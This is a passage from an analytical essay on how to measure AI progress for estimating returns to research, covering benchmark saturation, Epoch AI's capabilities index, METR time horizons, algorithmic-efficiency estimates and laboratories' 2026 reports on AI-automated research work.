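Laboratories publish too little about training for outsiders to calculate most compute-equivalent gains, but they nearly always publish benchmark scores. Scores also describe finished models, which are what most people have in mind when they talk about AI progress. These two features make a score an attractive choice for A.

### Why a percentage is a poor output variable

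FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. When the tier came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

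The size of that gain depends on what the analyst counts:

| Measure | July 2025 | September 2026 | Doublings or halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share solved | 5% | 97.6% | 4.3 |
| Share failed | 95% | 2.4% | 5.3 |
| Successes per failure | 0.053 | 41 | 9.6 |

If research input doubled in those 14 months, the last column would also be the shortcut estimate of r. After that, the first measure, the share solved, can rise only from 97.6% to 100%, which is 0.035 doublings. If research input doubled again, the estimate could therefore be no higher than 0.035, and a modeller who didn't know about the ceiling would conclude that returns to research had collapsed.

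The two scores also come from slightly different tests. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes Epoch AI's corrections, which addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If an expected answer is wrong, a correct solution is marked as a failure, which lowers the highest score a model can reach.

Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the task and carries out the model's actions, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference is larger than the difference between Astra's standard score and the 30.2% that Anthropic's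 Claude Opus 5 scored in July.

The foundation compares models on the standard harness, which makes sense if the question is what the model can do without its developer's tools. But OpenAI's engineers had to develop those tools, so someone measuring the output of all research at OpenAI has some reason to prefer the higher score obtained with them. A modeller can't switch harnesses partway through a series, because moving from the standard harness to OpenAI's would by itself cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

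### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A single test also covers only a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score zero on FrontierMath, even if some are much weaker than others, and recent models all get nearly everything right on older tests. Douglas and Verstyuk, Epoch AI, and others have therefore combined many benchmarks into one index.

The method behind Epoch AI's index appears in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues. They give each model an ability c, each benchmark a difficulty d and each benchmark a slope w, and suppose that

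score = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · (c − d)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is higher when the questions are more similar in difficulty. With a slope of 1, models half a unit below and half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty score 38% and 62%. With a slope of 5, they score 8% and 92%, because most of the questions become solvable at about the same ability.

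The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had scores on every benchmark, but enough had scores on several that the fit could compare models with no benchmark in common. For example, if model X beats model Y on one benchmark and Y beats Z on another, the fit can place X above Z. Ho, Denain and colleagues dropped models with three scores or fewer, then searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the remaining scores.

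Many sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes reproduce the benchmark scores equally well. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves c − d unchanged. Halving every ability and difficulty while doubling every slope leaves w · (c − d) unchanged. The zero and unit of the ability scale are therefore arbitrary, and Ho, Denain and colleagues fix them by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

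On this scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, a rise of 66%. Epoch AI's published index uses a different zero and unit, on which they score about 126 and 150, a rise of 19%. An r calculated from either percentage would therefore mean little.

Differences are more useful than percentages. Among models that set a new record when they came out, ability rose by about 0.55 a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This estimate hardly depends on which benchmarks are included. When Ho, Denain and colleagues repeatedly removed some at random, the median rate was 0.54.

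A known rate of ability growth helps interpret jumps like the one on FrontierMath Tier 4, where going from 5% to 97.6% requires w · (c − d) to rise by about 6.6. If ability kept rising at 0.55 a year, a slope of about 10 would explain the whole jump. If the slope were 5, ability would have had to rise about twice as fast as usual. The percentages alone are not enough to distinguish faster progress from a test whose problems were all about equally hard.

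### Why equal steps need not be equal amounts of research

The fit does not include researchers or their effort. A step of 0.1 is the rise in ability that multiplies successes per failure on WinoGrande by about 1.11, and equal steps need not take equal amounts of research. The historical record suggests that each step takes more research than the last, since ability has risen in a roughly straight line while research spending has grown exponentially. If research input doubles every year, each yearly gain of 0.55 uses twice as much of it as the gain before.

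The spacing of the scale also depends on the curve used to relate ability to score. On the logistic curve in the formula, raising a score from 90% to 95% takes 3.7 times as large an increase in ability as raising it from 50% to 55%. Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the two increases are equal. The two versions predicted withheld scores about equally well. So the data give strong evidence about how models rank, but weaker evidence about how far apart they are.

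The ranking gives each model a single number, which can't show that models have different strengths. Claude models do better than the fit predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. If a laboratory moved its researchers from images to code, its index could rise or fall depending on how many of the included benchmarks tested coding. Splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight, even if the split were arbitrary.

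### Converting the index into compute

Compute offers a way to give the index a unit that a research model can use. Within a family of models that one developer trained by the same recipe, ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

c = k · ln C + b

Here k is the gain in ability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho, Denain and colleagues convert this into a yearly efficiency gain as follows.

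1. Estimate k within each of three families from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average is 0.168.
2. For each record-setting model with a known training budget, calculate b = c − k · ln C.
3. Fit a line to b over time. It rises by about 0.297 a year.
4. Find how much extra compute would have produced the same rise. The factor is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

Their central estimate is therefore that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about 6-fold a year. They give a range of 1- to 50-fold, which comes mostly from disagreement about k. With only four models in each family, the choice of family makes a large difference:

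| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly gain in efficiency (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

All three rows concern the same progress at the frontier, and the model families are used only to estimate k, the effect of compute. A low k raises the estimate in two ways. Less of the frontier's rise is attributed to growing training budgets, so b rises faster, and each unit of b is equivalent to more compute. If research input doubled every year, the shortcut r would be 2.0 with the k from LLaMA 2 and 4.3 with the k from LLaMA 3.1. Ho, Denain and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

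Tracking the models with the highest b instead of the highest ability raises the central estimate to 9-fold. A regression that estimates the effects of compute and time together gives 20-fold, though the two effects are hard to separate, as in the regression on language-model loss. Pooling all models gives the lower estimate of 3.5-fold.

One of their checks doesn't use k. They grouped models with similar training budgets and measured how quickly the best ability in each group rose. The median was about 0.4 a year, not far from the 0.3 in the main calculation, but individual groups ranged from 0.1 to 1.6. This supports the view that software accounts for a good part of the index's growth, but the range is too wide to narrow the estimate much.

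### The time horizon

The time horizon has a familiar unit and a natural zero, so four hours is twice two hours whether the analyst writes them in hours or minutes. Percentage growth in the horizon therefore doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of zero, as percentage growth in the index does.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues. The calculation runs as follows.

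1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. The AI model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The paper found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) updated the figures using a suite of 228 tasks, up from 170. The new doubling times were 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Tadepalli quotes 95% intervals of 162 to 223 days for the first and 107 to 161 for the second. The three doubling times correspond to yearly growth of 3.6-fold, 6.9-fold and 17-fold, so the estimate depends heavily on the start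 date. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time for horizons at 80% success at 4.2 months, close to METR's 131 days.

Time horizons have no upper limit, but the tasks used to measure them have a maximum length. METR warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, it fails too rarely for METR to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours, so the measure has now reached a form of saturation. Longer tasks would help, but it is hard to get data on how long people take to complete them. Tadepalli counts 31 tasks that METR puts at eight hours or more, and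 only five of those lengths come from people who completed the task. The rest are estimates.

Errors in task lengths also affect the fit. METR (2026) suggested in a March note that correcting them might lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, with a plausible range from no change to 60%. The correction would change the growth rate because the errors mainly affect the strongest models, rather than all models in the same proportion. If the 30% error applied only at the end of a two-year series that doubled every 131 days, removing it would lower the estimated growth rate by about 9%, and r with it. This effect is small compared with that of the start date.

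A benchmark can also have few tasks in the range that matters. *how to game the metr plot*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range frontier models had reached at the time, and that their topics were public. A laboratory could raise its models' measured horizon by training on similar tasks, perhaps unintentionally. A commenter replied that six years of results and similar trends in other data support the trend. That is a fair defence of exponential growth in general, but a weaker one of any single model's score.

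### Equal ratios and equal difficulty

A ratio scale in human time need not be a ratio scale in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI models. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, requiring only that longer tasks be at least as hard on average. The estimated curve was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Their method also predicted results on withheld tasks better than METR's on all 12 of their measures, although for most individual AI models the difference was too small to be sure of.

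A model therefore needs far less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A modeller who fits the Jones law to the horizon would record both as the same growth in A. Returns to research would look high while models crossed the flat part and lower afterwards, even if researchers were equally productive throughout.

METR's published horizons partly avoid this problem, apparently because forcing a straight line through the whole range of tasks turned them into ability scores expressed in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability for each model, much as Epoch AI does, and found that after rescaling, METR's horizons followed those abilities almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the re-estimated horizons did.

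Ho, Denain and colleagues found a similar but looser link across many benchmarks (R² = 0.85). In their fit, the horizon in minutes is e^(3.69c − 4.58), so a one-unit rise in ability, c, multiplies the horizon by 40. Apart from noise, switching between the horizon and the exponential of the index therefore only multiplies r by a constant. The horizon is easier to grasp, because people can picture a four-hour task, but it is open to the same doubt about whether equal steps take equal research.

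The tasks also come mostly from software and research. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. This gap wouldn't affect r if horizons in every field grew at the same rate, but otherwise a modeller has to choose which field represents AI progress.

### Horizon as a function of effective compute

Horizon growth reflects bigger training runs as well as better algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker separate the two by assuming that they act only through their product. If Y is the horizon, A the efficiency of algorithms and C training compute, then

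Y = f(A · C)

for some increasing function f. Let γ be the elasticity of Y with respect to effective compute, A · C. Because the growth rates of A and C add,

g_Y = γ · (g_A + g_C), and therefore g_A = g_Y/γ − g_C

The second equation has the same form as Epoch AI's calculation. Both divide output growth by the effect of compute and then subtract compute growth, and the remainder counts as software.

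The elasticity γ is constant only if f is a power function, so that Y is proportional to (A · C)^γ. Since γ is the slope of log Y plotted against log effective compute, a constant γ gives a straight line. For any other f, the percentage change in Y from a 1% increase in effective compute depends on the current level of effective compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker give two arguments for a straight line. First, the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in their model requires a constant γ. Second, A stays the same within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families while C varies, and a single slope across both families explained 91% of the variation that remained after accounting for differences between families and benchmarks. They estimated most of these horizons from other benchmarks, and measured the Llama ones on METR's tasks with less care than usual.

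The points level off at the top, possibly because the larger Llama models trained on the same text as the smaller ones and so used their compute less efficiently. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla law raised the figure to 95%. The corrected slope gives a γ of about 0.454, so doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by 37%. Some bend remains, and a curve in which γ falls as compute grows fits slightly better, at 97%. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker don't regard evidence from two families as decisive. The same problem with training text could affect Epoch AI's estimates of k, and correcting it there would lower the estimated gain in efficiency.

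Using the value of 0.454, they estimate that A grows by 1.265 log points a year, or about 3.5-fold. The 95% interval is 0.667 to 3.614 log points, or about 2-fold to 37-fold.

### How much of the growth belongs to software

Tadepalli needs to know how fast the horizon would grow if training compute stood still. He takes the 3.5-fold estimate for algorithms and sets it against training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year. Since γ multiplies both, it cancels, and the share of horizon growth that belongs to software is

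g_A / (g_A + g_C) = 1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50) = 0.46

The interval around g_A gives a range of 0.31 to 0.71 for software's share. Tadepalli checks this against two other sources. In Epoch AI's index, software contributes 0.30 units of ability a year and compute contributes 0.27, which gives software a share of 0.52. The estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues from language-model loss gives 0.40.

The agreement is encouraging, but the three figures are not fully independent, because the two that measure finished models both take the effect of compute from Llama 3.1. The share also depends on which time-horizon trend the modeller uses. The table applies the formula for g_A to each of METR's doubling times, holding γ at 0.454 and compute growth at 4.5-fold a year.

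| Period | Doubling time | Implied growth of A per year | Share credited to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.8-fold | 0.47 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16-fold | 0.65 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 117-fold | 0.76 |

The first row nearly reproduces the 0.46, which comes from the longer trend. But Tadepalli applies that share to the faster growth since 2023, which implies that software alone would multiply the horizon by 2.4 a year. A share of 0.65 would raise that to 3.5. The difference has little effect on his forecast because the higher share is within his range and efficiency is usually the bottleneck in his simulations, so learning the exact share would remove only about 1% of the uncertainty about an explosion.

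The table is more troubling for a modeller who wants to use g_A as the output of research. A 117-fold yearly gain is hard to believe, since it is twice even MIRI's weighted average for catch-up. Algorithms may well have improved faster after 2023, but any speed-up that training compute can't explain would count as software progress under the formula, whatever caused it.

Longer reasoning is an obvious candidate. Reasoning models began to appear in late 2024, and every model that set a new record in Epoch AI's data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Ho, Denain and colleagues date a near-doubling in the growth of ability to April 2024, somewhat before those models, and suspect that reasoning contributed to the faster progress that followed. Training a model to reason well is research, but letting it write ten times as many tokens per answer is spending, which neither formula includes.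 If longer answers alone raised a model's ability by 0.2 on their scale, the calculation with k at 0.168 would show a 3.3-fold increase in training efficiency.

Heavier use of compute at run time could account for a large part of the measured progress. Suppose, as an illustration, that it produced half the growth in the horizon since 2023, about the proportion that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found for scores on GPQA Diamond. The implied growth of A would fall from 16-fold a year to 1.9-fold, and software's share of the remaining growth would fall from 0.65 to 0.29. With research input doubling every year, r would fall from 4.0 to 0.9.

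The models in a family share their data as well as their algorithms, so these methods count any improvement in data as an improvement in software. That is reasonable if researchers found better ways to filter or generate text. But if the laboratory paid thousands of experts to write practice problems for its models, the gain came partly from a larger budget, and a modeller who leaves that budget out of research input will overstate the returns to research.

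Testers could remove some of this ambiguity by giving old and new models the same compute limit per task. METR's tasks would suit this experiment because the time horizon could then measure how much longer the tasks are that newer models can finish with the same compute. The experiment wouldn't separate the effects of algorithms from those of data, and it might undervalue methods that work best with long reasoning. Testers would need to repeat the measurement at several compute limits to assess those methods.

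## Counts of innovations, papers and completed work

With the measures described so far, modellers infer progress from how well models perform. They can instead count what researchers finish, such as papers, patents, new training methods or changes to a laboratory's code. AI companies published several such counts in 2026, so they are among the most current evidence about AI research. But they are easy to misread, because the number of innovations behaves like the logarithm of efficiency.

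### From a count to a growth rate

Suppose every innovation that a laboratory adopts multiplies efficiency by the same factor f. After N innovations,

A = A₀ · f^N, and therefore N = ln(A/A₀) / ln f

If each innovation multiplies efficiency by a factor f of 1.2, tripling efficiency takes ln 3 / ln 1.2, or about six innovations, and six more triple it again. The efficiency of a laboratory that adopts six innovations every year therefore grows exponentially, even though its cumulative count of innovations grows linearly.

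If the laboratory adopts n innovations a year, the growth rate of A is

g_A = n · ln f

The yearly count is therefore proportional to the left-hand side of the Jones law. A modeller who instead uses the cumulative count as A is using a logarithm, and its percentage growth depends on how early the list starts.

To use the yearly count correctly, the modeller still needs a value for f, and the count does not help in choosing one. Suppose research input doubles in the year the laboratory adopts its six innovations. If f is 1.2, efficiency doubles 1.58 times, so the shortcut estimate of r is 1.58. The estimate falls to 0.83 if f is 1.1 and rises to 2.27 if f is 1.3.

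### Unequal, overlapping and secret innovations

Records in the NanoGPT speedrun vary greatly in how much they speed up training. The first 21, up to January 2025, sped it up by an average factor of about 1.14 each, and the next 57, up to March 2026, by only about 1.013. Measured by the number of records, progress sped up, because records came about one and a half times as often in the later period, but the monthly gain in log training speed fell to about a sixth of its earlier level.

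A minimum size for each entry narrows the spread, as in the contest that accepts a record only if it lowers the loss by at least 0.005. But a hundred smaller improvements, entered one at a time, would add nothing to the count.

Innovations also overlap. In the MIT ablations, four changes to the Transformer saved much less compute together than their separate gains implied. Counting innovations causes a similar error when one replaces another. Suppose one rule for updating a model's weights cuts compute 1.5-fold relative to the basic method, and a later rule cuts it 1.8-fold relative to that same method. Switching from the first rule to the second cuts compute only 1.2-fold, but a list of inventions includes both rules.

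Secrecy may be the most serious problem for anyone outside the companies. If laboratories go from adopting 20 innovations a year to 40, but publish a quarter of them instead of half, outsiders count 10 in both years. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a recent example of how much companies withhold. Anthropic let METR see internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If companies withhold the innovations that help research most, those missing from public lists are probably larger than average.

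### Who decides what counts

The available counts differ in who admits an entry and how long admission takes.

| Count | Who decides | Main selection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Reviewers, or only the authors for preprints | Favours novelty and omits methods that companies keep secret | Weeks to more than a year |
| Patents | Applicants, then patent examiners | Favours inventions worth protecting in public | Often years until a grant |
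| Named innovations | Whoever compiles the list | Favours methods that succeeded and became known | Often years, until a method has proved itself |
| Merged changes | The laboratory's own reviewers | Includes routine repairs along with new methods | Hours to weeks |

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) compared counts of papers and patents with measures based on benchmark performance. The yearly numbers of papers and patents grew about 7% a year over the full record, doubling about every ten years. The benchmark measures, which cover shorter periods, grew 26% to 32% a year, doubling every two and a half to three years. Since 2012, patents have grown about as fast as the benchmark measures. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that the computing power devoted to AI grew faster in those years than they estimated. A patent count can also rise because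 companies file more applications for the same amount of research.

Even the slow series, the yearly number of papers, which grows 7% a year, can be read in two very different ways. In Jones's 2004 model, A is the number of kinds of goods invented so far. If each paper adds one such invention, A eventually grows at a steady 7% a year too. If each paper instead multiplies efficiency by a small fixed factor, the growth rate of A is proportional to the yearly number of papers, so it doubles every decade.

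Douglas and Verstyuk's main benchmark measure is partly a count. It combines 8,858 pairings of a task with a dataset, and it rises both when a model improves on one of them and when researchers introduce a new one. The measure can therefore keep rising after models reach the maximum score on any single test, but it can also rise because more people are writing tests.

A list of named innovations is closer to what laboratories use. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute that went into developing them. Because the list was drawn from finished models, every entry had been adopted by at least one developer. This suits his question of how far limits on compute would hold back research. The list is less suitable for measuring a growth rate because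 it omits anything the two developers didn't disclose. It also omits recent ideas that neither model had time to use, so the number of innovations per year will tend to fall in the last years covered, even if research hasn't slowed.

Merged changes, which a laboratory has accepted into its main codebase, have almost no such delay. Some pass a demanding test, as at Beam, where developers try every change to pretraining on models of several sizes. Most get a lighter check. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an automated reviewer reads each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. A change can pass that check without improving any model. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of API errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The work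 was useful, but a modeller could reasonably count it as 800 innovations, one or none.

### What the laboratories reported in 2026

A modeller has to sort the companies' figures into inputs, activities and outputs before using them. Inputs are things that research uses, such as labour or compute. Activities are steps that researchers carry out, such as writing code. Outputs, for the Jones law, are improvements in models or in the methods for building them. The table sorts figures from *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

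| Figure | Reported value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of merged code, Anthropic | Over 80% in May | Share of an activity |
| Merged lines per engineer per day, Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter | Activity |
| Research and development that Claude "leads", Anthropic | 26% in August | Share of an activity |
| Agents at work at any one time, Anthropic | About 30,000 in August | Input |
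| Agent workdays per human workday, OpenAI | 3.1 in mid-August | Input |
| Experiments per active experimenter, OpenAI | Highest on record in August | Activity |
| Success rate of agents on researchers' tasks, OpenAI | Generally rising from January to July | Activity, with a check on quality |

None of these is an output in the Jones law's sense, and all come from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

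Anthropic can attribute to Claude over 80% of the lines of code merged to production, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers this measure conservative because its attribution system has gaps and some of the remaining lines are also machine-generated. Its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code.

Such a share is weak evidence of how much code is being written in total. A Claude share of 80% could mean that the total number of lines had grown fivefold while people wrote as many as before, or that the total had stayed the same while people wrote a fifth as many. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of low-value code.

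Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the source of the 26%, covers more than code. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it rates work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Less than 1% of the work was at AL4 in February. By August, more than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates under close direction, and none was at AL5.

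Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Even with perfect ratings, the index would measure who does the research, not how much gets done, so a laboratory could move from 26% to 52% by producing the same results with fewer people.

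OpenAI calculates agent workdays by dividing agents' running time into eight-hour days. An hour that an agent spends repeating a failed step counts as much as an hour in which it finds a serious bug. The total was below that of human labour until June 2026, so it rose quickly. A modeller should still enter it as part of I, with some adjustment for quality, because entering it as A would count growth in the research workforce as research output.

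Experiments are harder to classify as outputs or inputs, because engineering work produces them but Whitfill and Wu used the number of near-frontier experiments as an input to research. OpenAI notes that its available compute grew significantly over the same period, so some of the rise in experiments would probably have happened without agents.

The success rates come closest to measuring output. They cover only tasks with a verifiable outcome, and an automated classifier judged whether agents had completed what researchers asked. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI thinks this kind of metric could be more useful than code volume, which it says has an uncertain relationship to research progress. But a task can count as a success even when the agent runs an experiment that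 shows an idea doesn't work.

### From eight times the code to twice the progress

Anthropic says that an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a researcher at METR, used models to try to work out what that increase implies for research (Kwa 2026).

1. Let τ be the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and let their output be (code)^τ · (other work)^(1−τ).
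2. Suppose code rises eightfold while other work stays the same.
3. Output then rises by a factor of 8^τ. If τ is a half, that is √8, or 2.83.

The result hardly depends on how easily code substitutes for other work. Kwa varied the elasticity of substitution from 0.5 to 2, and the gain stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. When the two are hard to substitute, researchers who can code faster shift time to other work. To merge eight times as much code in less time, they must be coding about 23 times faster, and the hours they save make up for the lower value of extra code.

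The quality of the lines matters more. In a METR trial in early 2025, open-source developers added about 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with an interval of 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, the true increase is 4.4-fold. Kwa combines this with a model in which AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and gets a gain of about 1.8 to 2.1. People may also write code they would once have skipped. In a separate study of its staff, Anthropic found that 27% of Claude-assisted work was on tasks nobody would otherwise have done, including dashboards and other nice-to-have tools.

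Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, from coding agents alone. He presents it as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. The median respondent in Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff gave a much higher figure, and estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

Faster researchers don't speed up the whole laboratory by the same factor, because research also needs compute. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that overall progress rises with roughly the 0.55 power of the gain in labour, which would turn a 2.83-fold gain in labour into a 1.77-fold gain in progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling overall progress takes about a fivefold acceleration of labour. Assuming a power law, the same 2.83-fold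 gain would then speed up progress by a factor of about 1.6. Both conversions are guesses, but under either one, progress could less than double while code output rises eightfold.

METR's assessment of Anthropic provides a rough comparison. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found development to be about twice as fast as a year earlier. Code per person at Anthropic had roughly tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, from 2.5 to 8 times the old level. The periods don't match exactly, and AI may not account for all of the doubling in pace. Still, METR's figure is an estimate of output, so it is more relevant to A than any figure in the table. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that drawback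 and argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap.

Two studies of coding suggest how large the gap between activity and output can be. He and colleagues (July 2026) found pull requests, which are proposals to change shared code, at 2.09 times their baseline. Even if every proposal were as valuable as before, Kwa's formula would give a gain of only about 45% for people who spend half their time coding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that coding activity rose by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Activity therefore doubled up to 1.49 times and releases 0.38 times, so the choice between these measures could change an estimate of r about fourfold.

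Software releases differ from discoveries about AI, and the ratio may be different inside a frontier laboratory, but the same mechanism operates there. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and that staff have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. Work can accumulate at such a bottleneck for months, raising every count of activity while models improve at the same rate as before.

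### The case for counting

Counts have practical advantages that no other output measure shares. A laboratory can produce a count every day, whereas a new scaling law takes many training runs. Counting also doesn't require estimating a floor on loss or the effect of compute on a benchmark. Each counted item can also be traced to its source. METR could sort the speedrun's records into borrowed, adapted and original ideas because contestants submitted them one at a time, and a laboratory can label each merged change as the work of a person or an AI. Nobody can divide efficiency inferred as a residual in this way, because it is a single total.

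Kwa also argues that the amount of code is better evidence than how fast people write it. If AI makes coding 20 times faster but extra code is of little use, sensible researchers will spend their time elsewhere, and the total amount of code will rise less than 20-fold. The count therefore partly reflects the code's value, if people choose their work to advance research. Kwa admits that some may instead write more code because it has become more fun.

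A laboratory could keep most of these advantages by occasionally measuring the size of its innovations. Suppose it merges 60 changes to its training method in a quarter. It then trains one model with the old method and one with the new, and finds a joint gain of 1.35-fold. The average factor per change is 1.35^(1/60), or about 1.005, which allows for overlap because the laboratory tested the changes together. Until the next comparison, it can estimate the growth of A by counting changes. It would have to repeat the comparison often, since the average improvement per speedrun record fell from 14% to about 1% in under two years. If the gains depend on the size of the run, it would also have to make the comparison at several scales.

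## How published estimates of returns depend on the output chosen

Published estimates of r, the returns to research, range from below 1 to about 4. They differ in field, research input and statistical method as well as in output, so the spread alone doesn't show how much the choice of output matters. Tadepalli's calibration is closer to a controlled comparison because it uses four measures of efficiency with the same measure of research input.

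### Four outputs and one input

The input is the number of staff at leading AI laboratories, which has grown by about 0.86 log points (2.4-fold) a year since late 2022. Tadepalli averages his four efficiency rates before dividing by this growth rate. The values of r below come from dividing each of his rates separately. The last column uses the published interval for each efficiency rate and holds input growth at 0.86.

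| Efficiency measure | Period | Growth, log points a year | r | Range of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open-weight models at a fixed score | 2024–2025 | 1.17 | 1.36 | 0.50–2.22 |
| Pretraining compute at a fixed language-model loss | 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.68–2.15 |
| Training compute for image classification | 2012–2022 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.39–2.42 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale | 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 0.10 | none reported |

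The first three rows agree fairly well, considering how different the measurements are. All three ranges include 1, so none of them shows whether r is above or below 1.

The fourth row, from the MIT retraining experiments, is so low because of how it defines progress. In the version of the MIT paper that Tadepalli used, better algorithms raised efficiency 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gains that grow with the size of the training run account for a factor of 2,700, leaving only 2.6-fold for everything else. If a modeller counts the whole gain, about 0.80 log points a year, r is 0.93, but if they count only the part that is independent of scale, r is 0.10. This is the cleanest contrast available because both estimates use the same field, years and experiments.

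Neither number is a good estimate of what researchers would achieve with a fixed stock of chips. The higher one includes growth from larger training runs. The lower one omits gains from the Transformer, which saved compute even in small runs. Forethought's figure for runs held at 10¹⁸ operations, a doubling every 13 months, falls between the two. It equals 0.64 log points a year, which gives an r of about 0.74.

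Tadepalli gives the price-based rate half the weight in his average and each of the others a sixth. The average is 0.92, so his baseline r is 1.07, the same as for image classification alone. Without the scale-independent rate, the average would be 1.08 and r would be 1.26. He averages the rates because the price-based rate, although closest to what he wants to measure, comes from a few open models over a short period.

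Averaging is a sensible response to noise, but the four rates also measure different things. The width of his distribution comes from the uncertainty reported within each source, so disagreement between the sources does not widen it. His range for efficiency growth starts at 0.42, above one of the four rates he averaged.

### The estimates side by side

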